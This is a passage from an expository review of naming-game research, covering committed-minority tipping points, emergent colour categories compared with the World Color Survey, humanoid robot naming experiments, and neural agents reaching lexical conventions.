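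Two features of real social networks can slow or prevent agreement. When an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, consensus takes longer, though agents need less memory. When a network consists of tightly knit communities with few links between them, each community can get stuck on a different word, much as Steels's three clusters of agents did.

Lu and colleagues wanted to use the naming game to let wireless sensors scattered over an area agree on a label or an encryption key. They concede that engineers already have a quicker method, in which each sensor draws a random number and the group adopts the highest. On a grid, this takes a time proportional to √*N*, compared with *N* for the naming game. But an attacker could determine the result by planting a sensor with a very high number. Lu and colleagues regard the naming game's main advantage for this purpose as being that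 its outcome is harder to predict.

### Committed minorities

Once everyone uses the same word, nobody changes it under the rules of the game. When two populations with different words merge, the larger one normally keeps its word and the smaller one adopts it. In a very large population the slightest majority is enough, although in a small one the minority's word sometimes wins by chance.

Xie and colleagues studied what happens when some agents never adapt. A *committed minority* always says "wabo", while everyone else starts with only "lu" and plays by the usual rules. Because the committed agents never drop "wabo", consensus on "lu" is impossible, and any finite population eventually settles on "wabo". How long this takes depends on whether the committed agents make up more than 9.79% of the population.

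Below that share, the population settles into a balance. Committed agents keep teaching "wabo" to the others, but agents who now know both words mostly meet speakers of "lu" and soon drop "wabo" again. Just under the threshold, 65% of the population still knows only "lu" and about 16% knows both words. The majority switches only after a very unlikely series of games, and the average wait grows exponentially with the number of agents. Above the threshold, no such balance exists. Each agent that adopts "wabo" makes others more likely to adopt it, and "lu" dies out in a number of games that grows only as *N* ln *N*.

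The 10% figure has become well known, but it rests on specific assumptions. There are two words, everyone outside the minority starts on the same one, anyone can meet anyone, all agents speak equally often, both players delete after a success, and nobody is committed to the old word. Researchers have changed several of these:

| Change | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| Only the hearer updates | 7.18% |
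| Only the hearer updates, and the committed agents are the most active speakers | 0.1–0.2% |
| Agents have few neighbours | Slightly below 10% |
| The strength of commitment varies between agents | 10–40% |
| The other agents hold many different words | Falls as the variety increases |

The first two rows come from *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). When only hearers update, the two sides cannot balance once *p*² − 14*p* + 1 falls below zero, where *p* is the committed share. This gives an exact threshold of 7 − 4√3, or about 7.18%.

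They then made some agents speak far more often than others. When they chose the committed agents at random, the threshold stayed at 7.18%. When they chose the most talkative ones, it dropped to 0.1% in theory and about 0.2% in simulations, or 10 to 20 agents in their population of 10,000. This is the same threshold measured another way, because in the distribution they used, most agents hardly ever speak and the most active 0.1% do about 7% of all the talking. The threshold in this model depends on the minority's share of what agents hear, and its share of the population matters only when everyone speaks equally often.

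Mistry and colleagues also ran the game on a network of American political blogs from just before the 2004 presidential election. The blogs fell into two camps with few links between them, which made it harder for a committed minority to win over the whole network. The most active agents still kept their advantage.

The figure for sparse networks comes from simulations by Xie and colleagues, and *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (2013) confirms by calculation that the threshold shifts. The range of 10 to 40% comes from a review, *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017). The last row comes from *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015), and it weakens the case for choosing encryption keys this way. A population still divided among many words is easier to steer than one that has already settled, so an attacker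 might rig the choice of key with a few sensors that never change their word.

Xie and colleagues compare their threshold with the American civil rights movement, which they say began shortly after the Black share of the population passed 10%. The comparison doesn't hold up, because belonging to a group is not the same as being committed to a cause, many of the movement's supporters were white, and many of its opponents were just as unwilling to change. Equal treatment is also not an arbitrary convention like the choice between "lu" and "wabo". Xie and colleagues say that the model suits situations in which people lose little by changing their minds. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a threshold exists outside the model, and researchers have since looked for one in groups of people and groups of language models.

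### What the model leaves out

The minimal game needs only one object because it has no homonyms, or words with more than one meaning. Without homonyms, a population naming a hundred objects would be playing a hundred separate games. Some of the model's results may depend on this simplification. Baronchelli warns that the game probably works without feedback from hearers to speakers only because each word has a single possible meaning.

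The minimal naming game also leaves out perception. Both players always know which object they are naming, the hearer always recognises the word, and neither has to form categories.

The words differ only in when an agent invented them. None is shorter, easier to say or more like a familiar word, and no agent gains more from one than from another. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, relaxed the two-word game's fixed rules with two adjustable parameters. Committed minorities still had a critical size, but the parameters could change which states were stable and so the consensus the group reached.

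Deletion is probably the least human part of the design. A Briton who has a successful conversation about a "sidewalk" does not forget "pavement". The model does not distinguish between knowing a word and being willing to say it, so its agents, unlike Steels's, cannot understand a word they have stopped using.

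## Do emergent colour categories resemble human ones?

Agents that agree on colour words need not divide colours the way people do. Researchers compare the agents' categories with the World Color Survey, the main record of how speakers of unwritten languages name colours. Several models reproduce statistical patterns in the Survey, but their results depend heavily on how the experimenters model human eyesight.

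### The World Color Survey

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared the basic colour terms of 20 languages. A basic colour term is a single word that comes readily to mind, does not name a shade of another colour, and applies to more than a few kinds of object, unlike "blonde". *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* reports their finding that languages differ in how many of these terms they have (Italian has two for blue where English has one), but that the borders between terms tend to fall in roughly the same places. Languages also seem to acquire the terms in a fairly fixed order, starting with black and white (or dark and light), then red, green, yellow and blue.

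From 1976 to 1980 Berlin, Kay and William Merrifield extended the work to 110 languages of small, non-industrial societies. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* reports about 2,640 participants, or 24 per language. Each person named the colours of 330 chips, one at a time. Of these, 320 were strongly coloured, in 40 hues and eight levels of lightness, and ten ranged from white to black.

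Kay and Terry Regier tested in 2003 whether the languages were more alike than chance would make them. They found the centre of each colour term in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. For each term in one language, they measured the distance to the nearest term in another language. The sum over all terms and all pairs of languages is the *dispersion*:

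*D* = Σ (over pairs of languages *l*, *l*\*) Σ (over terms *c* in *l*) distance from *c* to the nearest term in *l*\*

Suppose the colours lay on a line, and one language had terms centred at 0.20 and 0.70 while another had terms centred at 0.25 and 0.60. The distances would be 0.05 and 0.10 in each direction, so *D* would be 0.30. A lower *D* means the languages are more alike.

Kay and Regier then made 1,000 artificial datasets by randomly rotating the terms in colour space. The artificial sets were on average 1.14 times as dispersed as the real one, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Real languages therefore tend to centre their terms in the same regions, near English pink or red, brown, yellow, green, blue and purple. The tendency is modest, and two languages can still differ a great deal.

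### Learning under shared constraints

Many researchers have taken these regularities as a sign that colour categories are inborn. Tony Belpaeme and Joris Bleys tested an alternative with simulated agents. The agents represented colours in the CIELAB colour space, where each category was a point that covered the colours nearest to it.

Belpaeme and Bleys, in *Colourful language and colour categories*, report preliminary results from four conditions. Agents either formed categories alone or also played guessing games, and they saw either random colours or colours from photographs of nature. Each condition had 105 separate populations of ten agents. Belpaeme and Bleys combined all the categories in each condition into one histogram and measured its distance from the Survey's histogram:

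| | Random colours | Colours from nature |
|---|---|---|
| Agents form categories alone | 0.0097 | 0.0084 |
| Agents also communicate | 0.0145 | 0.0099 |

All four histograms had distinct peaks, so the agents did not place their categories arbitrarily. But in both columns, the distance from human categories was larger with communication than without it. Belpaeme and Bleys could not explain why communicating about random colours gave the worst match. They also doubted their measure, which works poorly when two histograms are similar but one is slightly shifted.

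They attribute the peaks to two constraints that all the agents shared. CIELAB has an irregular shape, like two bumpy cones joined at the base, and categories work best when they are easy to tell apart. Together, these constraints push categories towards the same few positions.

In *Explaining Universal Colour Categories through a Constrained Acquisition Process*, a summary of their 2005 journal article, Bleys and Belpaeme argue that people could learn colour categories from each other and still end up with similar ones, because slight biases guide what they learn. The simulations show that this is possible, but not that the learning has to be social, since agents without language matched the Survey at least as well in the preliminary test.

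A later experiment used 110 populations, the same as the number of languages in the World Color Survey. Belpaeme and Bleys, in *The Subtle Interplay between Language and Category Acquisition*, report that the categories seemed arbitrary when they compared two populations. The common structure appeared only when they combined many populations.

### The category game

Another feature of human languages is that people can distinguish a vast number of colours but get by with about ten basic words for them. In *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories* (2008), the physicists Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto designed a simpler game to find out whether conversation alone could produce such a small vocabulary.

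In their *category game*, a colour is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for its hue. Each agent divides this line into segments, called *perceptual categories*, and keeps a list of words for each. At first an agent has a single category that covers the whole line and has no name. A round runs as follows:

1. The program draws a speaker and a hearer at random and shows them two or more colours, one of which is the topic. The colours are never closer together than a minimum distance, *d*, the smallest difference that the agents can notice.
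2. If another colour falls in the same category as the topic, the speaker splits the category halfway between them. Both new categories keep the old words, and each also gets a newly invented one.
3. The speaker says the word that last succeeded for the topic's category. If none has, it says the category's new word.
4. The hearer looks for colours that fall in a category with that word. It points to one, choosing at random if there are several.
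5. The speaker points to the topic. If the hearer's categories do not yet separate the topic from the other colours, it splits one in the same way.
6. After a success, both agents delete all other words for the topic's category, as in the minimal naming game. After a failure, the hearer adds the speaker's word to its own category for the topic.

Suppose two new agents see colours at 0.30 and 0.62, and the topic is 0.62. The speaker splits its line at 0.46, invents "wabo" for the lower part and "lu" for the upper part, and says "lu". The hearer does not know the word, so the round fails. The hearer also splits its line at 0.46, invents "pida" and "gofu" for the two parts, and then adds "lu" as a second word for the upper part.

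In the next round the same speaker sees 0.20 and 0.70, chooses 0.70 and says "lu" again. The hearer has "lu" on its list for the upper part, points to 0.70 and deletes "gofu".

| | Speaker, below 0.46 | Speaker, above 0.46 | Hearer, below 0.46 | Hearer, above 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the failure | wabo | lu | pida | gofu, lu |
| After the success | wabo | lu | pida | lu |

### How names merge

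Agents see different scenes, so they rarely split the line in exactly the same places. These small mismatches allow a word to spread from one category to the next.

Suppose the speaker calls colours from 0.30 to 0.46 "wabo" and higher ones "lu", while the hearer switches from "wabo" to "lu" at 0.50. The topic is 0.48, and the only other colour is 0.10. The speaker says "lu", but neither colour falls in the hearer's "lu" category. The round fails, and the hearer adds "lu" alongside "wabo" as a name for its category from 0.30 to 0.50.

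If the next topic in that category also falls between 0.46 and 0.50, "lu" succeeds and the hearer deletes "wabo". The hearer then has two neighbouring perceptual categories with the same name, which form one *linguistic category*. If the topic falls between 0.30 and 0.46 instead, "wabo" succeeds and the hearer deletes "lu". With the same speaker and evenly spread topics, "lu" has a one in five chance of replacing "wabo", because the gap takes up 0.04 of a category 0.20 wide. A gap of 0.01 would reduce the chance to one in twenty.

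Names merge quickly at first, when the agents' boundaries are far apart, and very slowly once the remaining boundaries nearly coincide. In simulations with 100 agents, Puglisi and colleagues found that the agents' perceptual boundaries were only 60 to 70% aligned, but their linguistic boundaries could be more than 90% aligned, so most rounds succeeded even though the agents divided the line into different perceptual categories.

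The rules require each agent to have between 1/*d* and 2/*d* perceptual categories, or 100 to 200 if *d* is 0.01. The number of names usually settles at about 10 to 30. Sharper eyesight (a smaller *d*) adds perceptual categories but eventually makes almost no difference to the number of names. In earlier models, the number of names rose in proportion to 1/*d*.

A review, *Cultural Evolution of Categorization* (2018), argues that the small number of linguistic categories is probably an artefact, because agents can eliminate names but not perceptual categories. The rules do practically guarantee that agents will end up with fewer names than perceptual categories, but they do not by themselves explain why merging almost stops at ten or twenty names instead of continuing to one.

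### A state that lasts but is not final

Given enough time, colour names keep merging until a single word covers every colour, which would leave hearers unable to tell which colour a speaker meant. No arrangement with more than one name is stable, because the boundaries between names keep drifting.

Mukherjee, Tria and colleagues (2011), in *Aging in language dynamics*, compare the process to the formation of glass. A liquid that cools fast enough can freeze in a disordered state before it forms a crystal, even though the crystal would be more stable. The category game gets stuck in a similar way. Agents usually reach a shared pattern after about 10,000 games each, and the pattern can then last for a million games each. How long it lasts grows roughly as *N*⁴·⁵, where *N* is the number of agents, so doubling the population makes it last about 23 times as many games.

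The pattern also changes more slowly as it ages. The overlap between a population's categories at two times, *s* and *t*, depends on *t*⁰·²⁵ − *s*⁰·²⁵, so a population 16 times as old takes about eight times as long to change by the same amount. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that real languages may work this way too, seeming fixed to their speakers while still changing.

The agents in the category game end up with a small number of names because merging slows until further mergers are extremely rare. Nothing in the rules favours ten words over three.

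### Human and flat eyesight

The smallest change in wavelength that a person can see, called the *just-noticeable difference*, varies along the spectrum. In *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns*, Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2009; journal version 2010) used the human curve for this difference as the minimum distance in the category game. For comparison, they gave other populations a constant minimum distance of 0.0143, the average of the human curve.

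They grouped the simulated populations into "worlds" of 50 populations with 50 agents each, and calculated Kay and Regier's dispersion for every world.

| | More dispersed | Less dispersed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated languages | Flat curve | Human curve | About 1.14 |
| Real languages | Randomly rotated Survey data | Survey data | 1.14 |

The match is striking because nobody told the agents which colours people name, but it doesn't show that their categories resemble human ones. Dispersion measures how much the populations resemble each other, so they could have clustered around colours that no human language favours and still produced a ratio of 1.14. Baronchelli and colleagues also report that their results stayed within 10% of the Survey figure when they varied the number of agents and other settings. However, that range includes a ratio of 1.03, which would mean hardly any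 extra clustering.

A follow-up, *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi, 2013), tested how much the shape of the curve matters by trying several artificial ones. Curves with more peaks and dips made the populations too similar to each other. An upside-down human curve, which gives agents sharp eyesight where people's is poor, also fitted the Survey less well, though not dramatically. This confirms that the ratio is a weak test of where the categories lie.

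An extended version of the game largely reproduces the order in which languages acquire colour terms. Simulated populations agreed first on names for the hues that people distinguish least well, in the order red, violet, green or yellow, blue, then orange and cyan. This fits the human order except for violet, which is not among the first six terms in human languages.

Eyesight did not fully determine the outcome in any one population. Of 5,000 populations with the human curve, most had between 9 and 19 names, and about 1,300 had exactly 14. Some of those 1,300 had categories very far from the average pattern, and such cases were more common than in a model that placed 14 centres at random, with its distances rescaled for comparison. Baronchelli and colleagues conclude that early accidents can keep a population from reaching the pattern its eyesight favours, and that colour naming is not simply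 a search for the best solution.

The category game covers only hue. In *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2019) used 2,734 real colours spread through all three dimensions of CIELAB. In a second set of simulations, they rotated each colour by a random angle around the lightness axis, which changed the distances between colours. The languages that emerged from the rotated colours were 1.40 times as dispersed as those from the real colours with 50 agents, and 1.56 times as dispersed with 200.

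Gong and colleagues also tested where the categories lay. With real colours, many simulated categories had centres near those in the Survey's languages, including red, yellow, green and blue. The distance between the simulated and human peaks was 14.6 with real colours and 21.5 with rotated ones. This is better evidence of resemblance than the dispersion ratio. Gong and colleagues conclude that perception plays the main role and culture an auxiliary one. However, they varied only the agents' perception and kept communication the same, so the experiment cannot show how much communication contributed.

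### Colour words as efficient compression

In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) propose a different explanation, that languages efficiently balance ease of learning against precision. A single colour word would be very easy to learn but would give the hearer no information, while a separate name for each of the 330 chips would be precise but hard to learn.

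They use a method from information theory called the *information bottleneck*. *Complexity* is the number of bits of information that a word carries about the colour the speaker has in mind. *Accuracy* is how much of the relevant information about that colour reaches the hearer. An efficient vocabulary minimises

complexity − β × accuracy

where β sets how much accuracy is worth. If a language has *k* equally common words with sharp boundaries, its complexity is log₂ *k*. One word gives 0 bits, four words give 2, and 330 words give about 8.4. The Survey's languages range from 0.84 to 2.65 bits, and the upper figure corresponds to about six equally common words.

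Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real languages come close to the maximum accuracy possible for their level of complexity. Small changes in β, which sets the balance between complexity and accuracy, also account for much of the variation between languages. On this view, languages differ mainly in how they balance the two.

But a colour vocabulary can be efficient without resembling a human one. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial vocabularies by choosing random colours as the centres of categories. Almost all were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than the human ones, but 38% of them were unlike any language in the Survey.

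Carlsson and colleagues then looked for a process that would produce human-like colour categories. They built a chain of generations, each a pair of neural networks, a speaker and a listener. Each new speaker learnt from 300 examples of its predecessor's colour names. The pair then played a communication game that rewarded them more the closer the listener's chosen colour was to the speaker's. Finally, the speaker produced examples for the next generation.

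| Process | Result |
|---|---|
| Learning and communication | Efficient, and within the human range of complexity |
| Learning only | Efficient but often too simple; about 6% ended with one category for all colours |
| Communication only | Informative but often too complex |

The combined process stayed within the human range even when the networks had 100 words available. It also made efficient but unhuman vocabularies more like human ones. After the networks had learnt and used these vocabularies, the average dissimilarity to the nearest Survey language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and the vocabularies became slightly more efficient.

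### Telling history from efficiency

The two explanations are partly compatible, because the category game describes a process and compression describes a result that some process would have to reach. Both also build in human colour perception, so the clustering of languages around similar colours is not evidence for one over the other. Finer categories for common colours are not decisive either, because the category game also produces them.

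Changes over time would be more informative. In the category game, the number of names falls to a plateau and eventually drops further, but Berlin and Kay's order implies that languages gain colour terms. Puglisi and colleagues suggest that larger societies have more terms because more people take part in the negotiation. However, Mukherjee and colleagues later found that the plateau hardly rises with population size, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion. Compression can explain the growth more easily, because a society with more use for exact colour words would have a higher β. Records of a language that gained terms without gaining speakers would favour the compression explanation.

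Unusual languages could also help settle the matter. If a population can get stuck with a poor arrangement because of its history, some languages should be well below the maximum accuracy for their complexity. An unusual pattern alone would not show this, because many patterns unlike those of human languages are efficient. The Survey may also be too small for this test. Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi decided not to look for extreme cases in it because too few of its languages have the same number of terms.

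Languages with three colour terms are the one case in which the most efficient vocabulary differs clearly from those that people use. Most of the three-term vocabularies that Carlsson and colleagues obtained from their networks resembled the human ones, and a smaller group resembled the theoretical optimum. This suggests that how a language develops can affect its colour vocabulary even when the result is close to efficient. However, about 7% of the networks' four-term vocabularies had separate words for green and blue but no clear word for dark colours, a combination that the Survey does not contain.

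### Neural agents that start with English

Agents in all these models begin without colour words. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) instead gave neural networks an existing vocabulary to see how use would change it. The speaker sees a target colour and two others, and says one word. The listener sees the same three colours in random order and has to pick the target.

The networks learnt English colour names from about 12,400 successful rounds of this game between people. They then played with each other and adjusted to improve the listener's choices. Like people, they used more specific words when the colours were hard to tell apart. In the human data, speakers called one chip "green" when it was next to a grey and a blue chip, but "sage" when it was next to two other greens.

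The networks' categories were less human-like. After the games, a word such as "green" could cover scattered patches of colour separated by colours with other names. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) measured this with a score called *convexity*. For each word, they drew the smallest region without dents or holes that contained every colour with that name, then calculated the share of colours in the region that had the name. If 8 out of 10 did, the word's convexity was 0.8. They then averaged the scores over all words.

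They tried two remedies. One was to repeat the examples of rare words during the first stage of training, until each word had at least 100 or 200 examples. The other was to have the speaker play with 5 or 30 listeners in turn. In the table, drift is the average distance in CIELAB between the networks' typical colour for a word and the human one.

| | Words used | Convexity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
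| After learning English, before any games | 13.6 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| 1 listener | 31.8 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| 30 listeners | 21.7 | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| 30 listeners, at least 100 examples | 29.7 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
| 30 listeners, at least 200 examples | 37.2 | 0.26 | 27.7 |
| People | 49.0 | 0.32 | – |

Categories became more convex with more listeners, probably because a speaker could no longer rely on conventions shared with only one partner. Zhang and colleagues consider 30 listeners with at least 100 examples the best overall balance. That setup's convexity of 0.37 is above the human figure, and 30 listeners without extra examples came closer, at 0.31. But the words in the setup without extra examples had drifted furthest from English, so a human level of convexity does not guarantee human categories.

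The human score of 0.32 looks low for categories that many researchers regard as convex. Using a similar measure, Carlsson and colleagues found that colour categories in the Survey's languages were highly convex. But they gave each chip only its most common name and gave larger categories more weight, whereas Zhang and colleagues weighted rare and common words equally.

The effect of having more listeners is also hard to isolate, because the total amount of play stayed the same. Each of 30 listeners practised with the speaker only a thirtieth as much as a single listener would have.

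In every version, the games raised the listener's accuracy from about 87% to between 92 and 94%, but moved the words further from their English meanings. The networks' reward depended only on whether the listener picked the right colour, so it did not favour the English meanings over others that worked as well.

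## Humanoid robots and neural networks in naming games

An agent in the minimal naming game always knows which object it is naming. A robot has to work this out from camera images, and a block looks different after someone knocks it over. A proper name has to stay with the same individual even when its appearance changes. The Talking Heads robots of 1999 avoided this problem by naming categories such as "left" or "green", which apply to whatever fits them at the time.

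### The Proper Naming Game

In January 2007 Steels, Martin Loetzsch and Michael Spranger worked on this problem at Sony's laboratory in Tokyo. They used QRIO, a humanoid robot about 60 cm tall with cameras in its head. Steels describes how ten agents took turns in the robots' bodies and tried to agree on names for 15 objects. Nobody told the agents how many objects there were. The experimenters added objects, moved them and laid them on their sides, sometimes while the robots were watching.

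The robots played a version of the guessing game. QRIO could not see a pointing gesture clearly enough to follow it, so the software again transmitted the direction of the gesture. The other robot still had to work out which object lay in that direction from where it stood.

Each agent linked what it saw to a name through four layers, which Steels calls a *semiotic network*:

1. **Sensory experiences** are the measurements of each object in the current scene, such as its colour, width and height.
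2. **Prototypical views** summarise similar past experiences, with a typical value and a tolerated range for each measurement.
3. **Individuals** are the objects that the agent believes exist. One individual can have several views.
4. **Names** are the words for those individuals.

Every link has a weight between 0 and 1. The speaker follows the links from the topic to its possible names, adds up the weights along each path and says the name at the end of the best one. The hearer follows the links in the opposite direction.

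Only the hearer changes its scores for names. De Vylder had found that agents adapt faster this way. After a success, the score of the link the hearer used moves a fifth of the way towards 1, and the scores of competing links fall by a fifth. A score of 0.5 rises to 0.6, for example, and a competing score of 0.5 falls to 0.4.

The agents could safely assume that two objects seen at the same time were different individuals. If both matched the same stored view, an agent created a new view and a new individual.

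With these rules, more than 90% of games succeeded, but the agents' networks contained far more than 15 individuals. The agents had been naming views of the objects, so a block could have one name when standing and another when lying down. This did not show in the success rate, because a hearer that knew both names would pick the right object either way.

Steels's group then let the agents use the vision system to track objects from one camera image to the next. When an experimenter tipped over a block in front of a robot, tracking linked the two views to one object, and the agent merged the two individuals. In Steels's example, a robot had associated one object with "valiba" in one scene and "dazere" in the next. The merged individual kept both names, which then competed like any other synonyms. Tracking reduced the number of individuals to 15, and success stayed as high as before.

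Steels had wanted to find out how language could help robots recognise individuals, but in this experiment they did so mostly by tracking. The scoring rule even makes it hard for a name to link two views of the same object. If a hearer has stored a standing block and a fallen block as separate individuals and learns "dazere" for both, it treats the name as ambiguous, and each success with one individual weakens the name's link to the other. Names become useful after the robot merges the two individuals, when competition between names can leave the population with one name per object.

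Steels reports the size of the vocabulary rather than its coherence. The number of names rose to a peak and then fell as the agents settled on fewer. The count of 15 individuals is encouraging but does not by itself show that every agent had grouped the views correctly.

Tracking also works only while an object stays in sight. Steels points out that people can identify an object without tracking it. If we see someone carry a refrigerator into a building and later find the same person with a refrigerator on the top floor, we assume it is the same refrigerator. The robots could not make this inference.

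### Words that connect seeing and doing

In a related game, the speaker named a posture, such as raising both arms, and the hearer had to adopt it. The speaker nodded if the hearer was right and otherwise demonstrated the posture. Steels's group first ran this game on QRIO and later on Myon, a humanoid robot from Humboldt University in Berlin.

The hard part for each robot was recognising a posture it saw in another robot as one it could adopt itself. The experimenters taught each robot its movements by moving its limbs, then placed it in front of a mirror so that it could link each movement to its appearance. With ten agents and ten postures, the success rate passed 90% after 1,000 games, or about 200 per agent, and reached 100% after about 2,000.

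The agents could also learn these links without a mirror. An agent that had learnt a word by watching a demonstration could later try a movement when it heard the word, and learn from the speaker's reaction whether the movement was right. In this version, the word does help the agent connect two very different experiences, seeing a movement and making it.

### When two robots see different colours

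The robots' viewpoints also affected how they measured an object's colour. *The grounded colour naming game* (Bleys, Loetzsch and colleagues, 2009) examines how much this matters, and *Language strategies for the domain of colour* (Bleys, 2015) describes the experiment in detail. Two QRIOs looked at scenes of two to four objects, drawn from a set of ten geometric objects and ten toys. The software averaged the colour of each object's pixels and converted the result to CIELAB, the colour space used in the earlier colour simulations.

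In one scene, the robots obtained these readings for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow:

| Object | First robot | Second robot | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow duck | 50.5, 26.7, 39.6 | 62.2, 27.9, 52.5 | 17.5 |
| Bluish-green object | 51.2, −17.1, −14.0 | 52.8, −20.1, −11.3 | 4.3 |
| Blue object | 35.5, 7.7, −40.7 | 35.6, 7.2, −39.0 | 1.8 |

The average distance across all scenes was 6.7, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The duck was therefore an unusually difficult case.

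Bleys compared three conditions to measure the effect on communication. In the first, both agents received the same randomly chosen colour chips. In the second, both received the readings of a single robot. In the third, each used its own robot's readings. The difference between the second and third conditions shows how much separate viewpoints impair communication.

Two agents that already shared the English colour categories succeeded in roughly 80% of games. Seeing the objects from separate viewpoints lowered their success, but Bleys calls the effect "rather limited" and shows it in a chart without stating its size. Most failures happened because the agents' categories could not distinguish the topic from the other objects.

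Populations of ten agents that formed their own categories did better than the agents with English ones, mainly because they developed about 20 categories instead of eight. Agents that started with the English categories but could adjust them also improved in all three conditions.

The choice of objects influenced the categories more than the difference in viewpoint did. Bleys limited the agents to eight categories and tested them on 86 colour chips that English speakers name unanimously. Agents that had learnt from random chips named 31 correctly on average. Those that had learnt from real objects named 49 with shared readings and 46 with separate ones. Bleys attributes the higher scores to the objects, which were good examples of English colour categories. People choose the colours of toys and boxes, so the agents may have picked up human categories from the objects.

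Constant office lighting kept the robots' readings similar. Bleys also cites an earlier analysis of the same recordings, which found that colour varied less between viewpoints than any other property. The result therefore shows that agents can tolerate modest differences in perception, but not how they would perform under changing light or with names that depend on position.

### Replacing trees and tables with networks

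The robots' designers decided how agents would store categories, names and scores. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (November 2026), from Steels's former laboratory in Brussels and the University of Namur, describes agents that learn more of this themselves. Each agent has two small neural networks. One turns the measurements of an object into a list of 64 numbers, and the other turns each of 100 possible words into a list of the same length. The more closely a word's list matches an object's, the better the word fits the object.

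These networks replace both the discrimination trees and the table of scores. A word's meaning is the range of objects it matches, and the agent has no separate category such as [red] with a word attached to it.

The speaker looks for a word that fits the topic much better than it fits anything else in view. Suppose there are three objects and two candidate words:

| | Fit to topic | Best fit to another object | Difference |
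|---|---|---|---|
| Word 12 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Word 47 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Word 12 fits the topic better than word 47 does, but it fits another object almost as well, so the speaker will probably say word 47. The actual calculation uses a smooth version of this difference in fit that takes all the other objects into account. The listener then picks the object that best fits the word.

Both agents adjust their networks after the game:

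- If the game succeeded, the speaker becomes more likely to use the same word in a similar scene. After a failure it changes nothing.
- The listener, which finds out the topic after a failure, strengthens the match between the word and the topic.
- The listener also imitates the speaker by becoming more likely to say that word itself for that topic in that scene.

The rules have an effect similar to lateral inhibition, although they do not explicitly include it. The probabilities of an agent's 100 words must add up to 1, so making one word more likely makes the others less likely.

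All 100 words in this model are available from the start, so agents do not invent any. Each agent's network begins with random values, which give the agent its own arbitrary preferences. The population has to settle on a common use for some of these words.

### Success without a common language

The researchers tested groups of ten agents on colour patches, everyday objects, celebrity faces and photographs of everyday scenes. They measured coherence as the probability that two randomly chosen agents would use the same word for the same topic in the same scene. This measure is stricter than Steels's. If eight of ten agents prefer one word and two prefer another, Steels's coherence is 0.80, but the probability that two random agents agree is only 0.64.

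For comparison, they also trained groups in which five agents always spoke and five always listened. The table shows the results after two million games. "Words" is the number of words that made up 95% of everything the agents said.

| Images (objects in view) | Both roles: success | Both roles: coherence | Both roles: words | Fixed roles: success | Fixed roles: coherence | Fixed roles: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
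| Colours (3) | 99% | 93% | 9 | 97% | 6% | 30 |
| Everyday objects (2) | 100% | 94% | 4 | 98% | 2% | 20 |
| Faces (10) | 97% | 83% | 36 | 89% | 14% | 62 |
| Everyday scenes (10) | 97% | 82% | 33 | 83% | 10% | 58 |

The everyday objects give the clearest example of success without coherence. With fixed roles, two speakers almost never used the same word, yet 98% of games succeeded because the listeners had learnt the words of all five speakers. Agents that played both roles needed about four words between them, while the five fixed speakers used about 20, which suggests that each speaker had its own vocabulary of about four words.

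Fixed speakers have little reason to agree, because they never hear each other. An agent that plays both roles picks up words as a listener and passes them on as a speaker. A shortage of words can also force speakers to use the same ones. When the fixed-role groups had only ten words for the faces, coherence rose to 81%, but with 500 words it fell to 6%. Agents that played both roles settled on 31 to 35 words for the faces whenever at least 35 were available.

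Imitation also increased coherence. Without it, agents that played both roles were about as successful, but their coherence fell from 94% to 54% for everyday objects and from 83% to 68% for faces. Adding imitation to the fixed-role groups raised coherence for faces from 14% to just 19%.

A newcomer learnt to understand a vocabulary faster when it was more coherent. In populations of 100 agents naming colours, it needed about 10,000 games to reach 95% success if the others had learnt without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 if they had imitated strongly. Coherent populations also used fewer words, so part of the advantage came from having less to learn.

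Some words for faces combined several features. The agents used one mostly for young, smiling and blond people, and another for grey-haired men. They had no reason to separate features that usually occurred together, just as Steels's agents had trouble separating "tall" from "large".

### A thousand neural agents

The researchers also trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on the everyday objects, until each agent had played about 100,000 games:

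| Agents | Total games | Success | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 5 million | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 95.9% | 92.0% |

Coherence did not suffer in larger populations. This is compatible with the finding that each agent in the minimal naming game has to play more games as the population grows. In that game, a population of 1,000 invents about 500 competing words, but the neural agents never have more than 100. They also played a fixed and generous number of games, so the test does not show how quickly each population reached agreement. The test used the easiest of the image sets, with two objects in view and about four words to agree on.

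In populations of 100 agents naming faces, success fell when the same pairs played many games in a row instead of changing partners often, even if the agents learnt after every game. Updating the agents only once per batch of 10 to 500 games, as is common in machine learning, lowered both success and coherence.

### Agreement on words from outside

Both agents in these neural games receive identical measurements of each object. For the three sets of photographs, the measurements come from large vision networks that other researchers had already trained. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) helps show how much agreement such shared perception can produce by itself. It uses DINOv2, the vision network that also processed the faces and everyday scenes, and keeps it *frozen*, meaning nothing the agents learn can change it.

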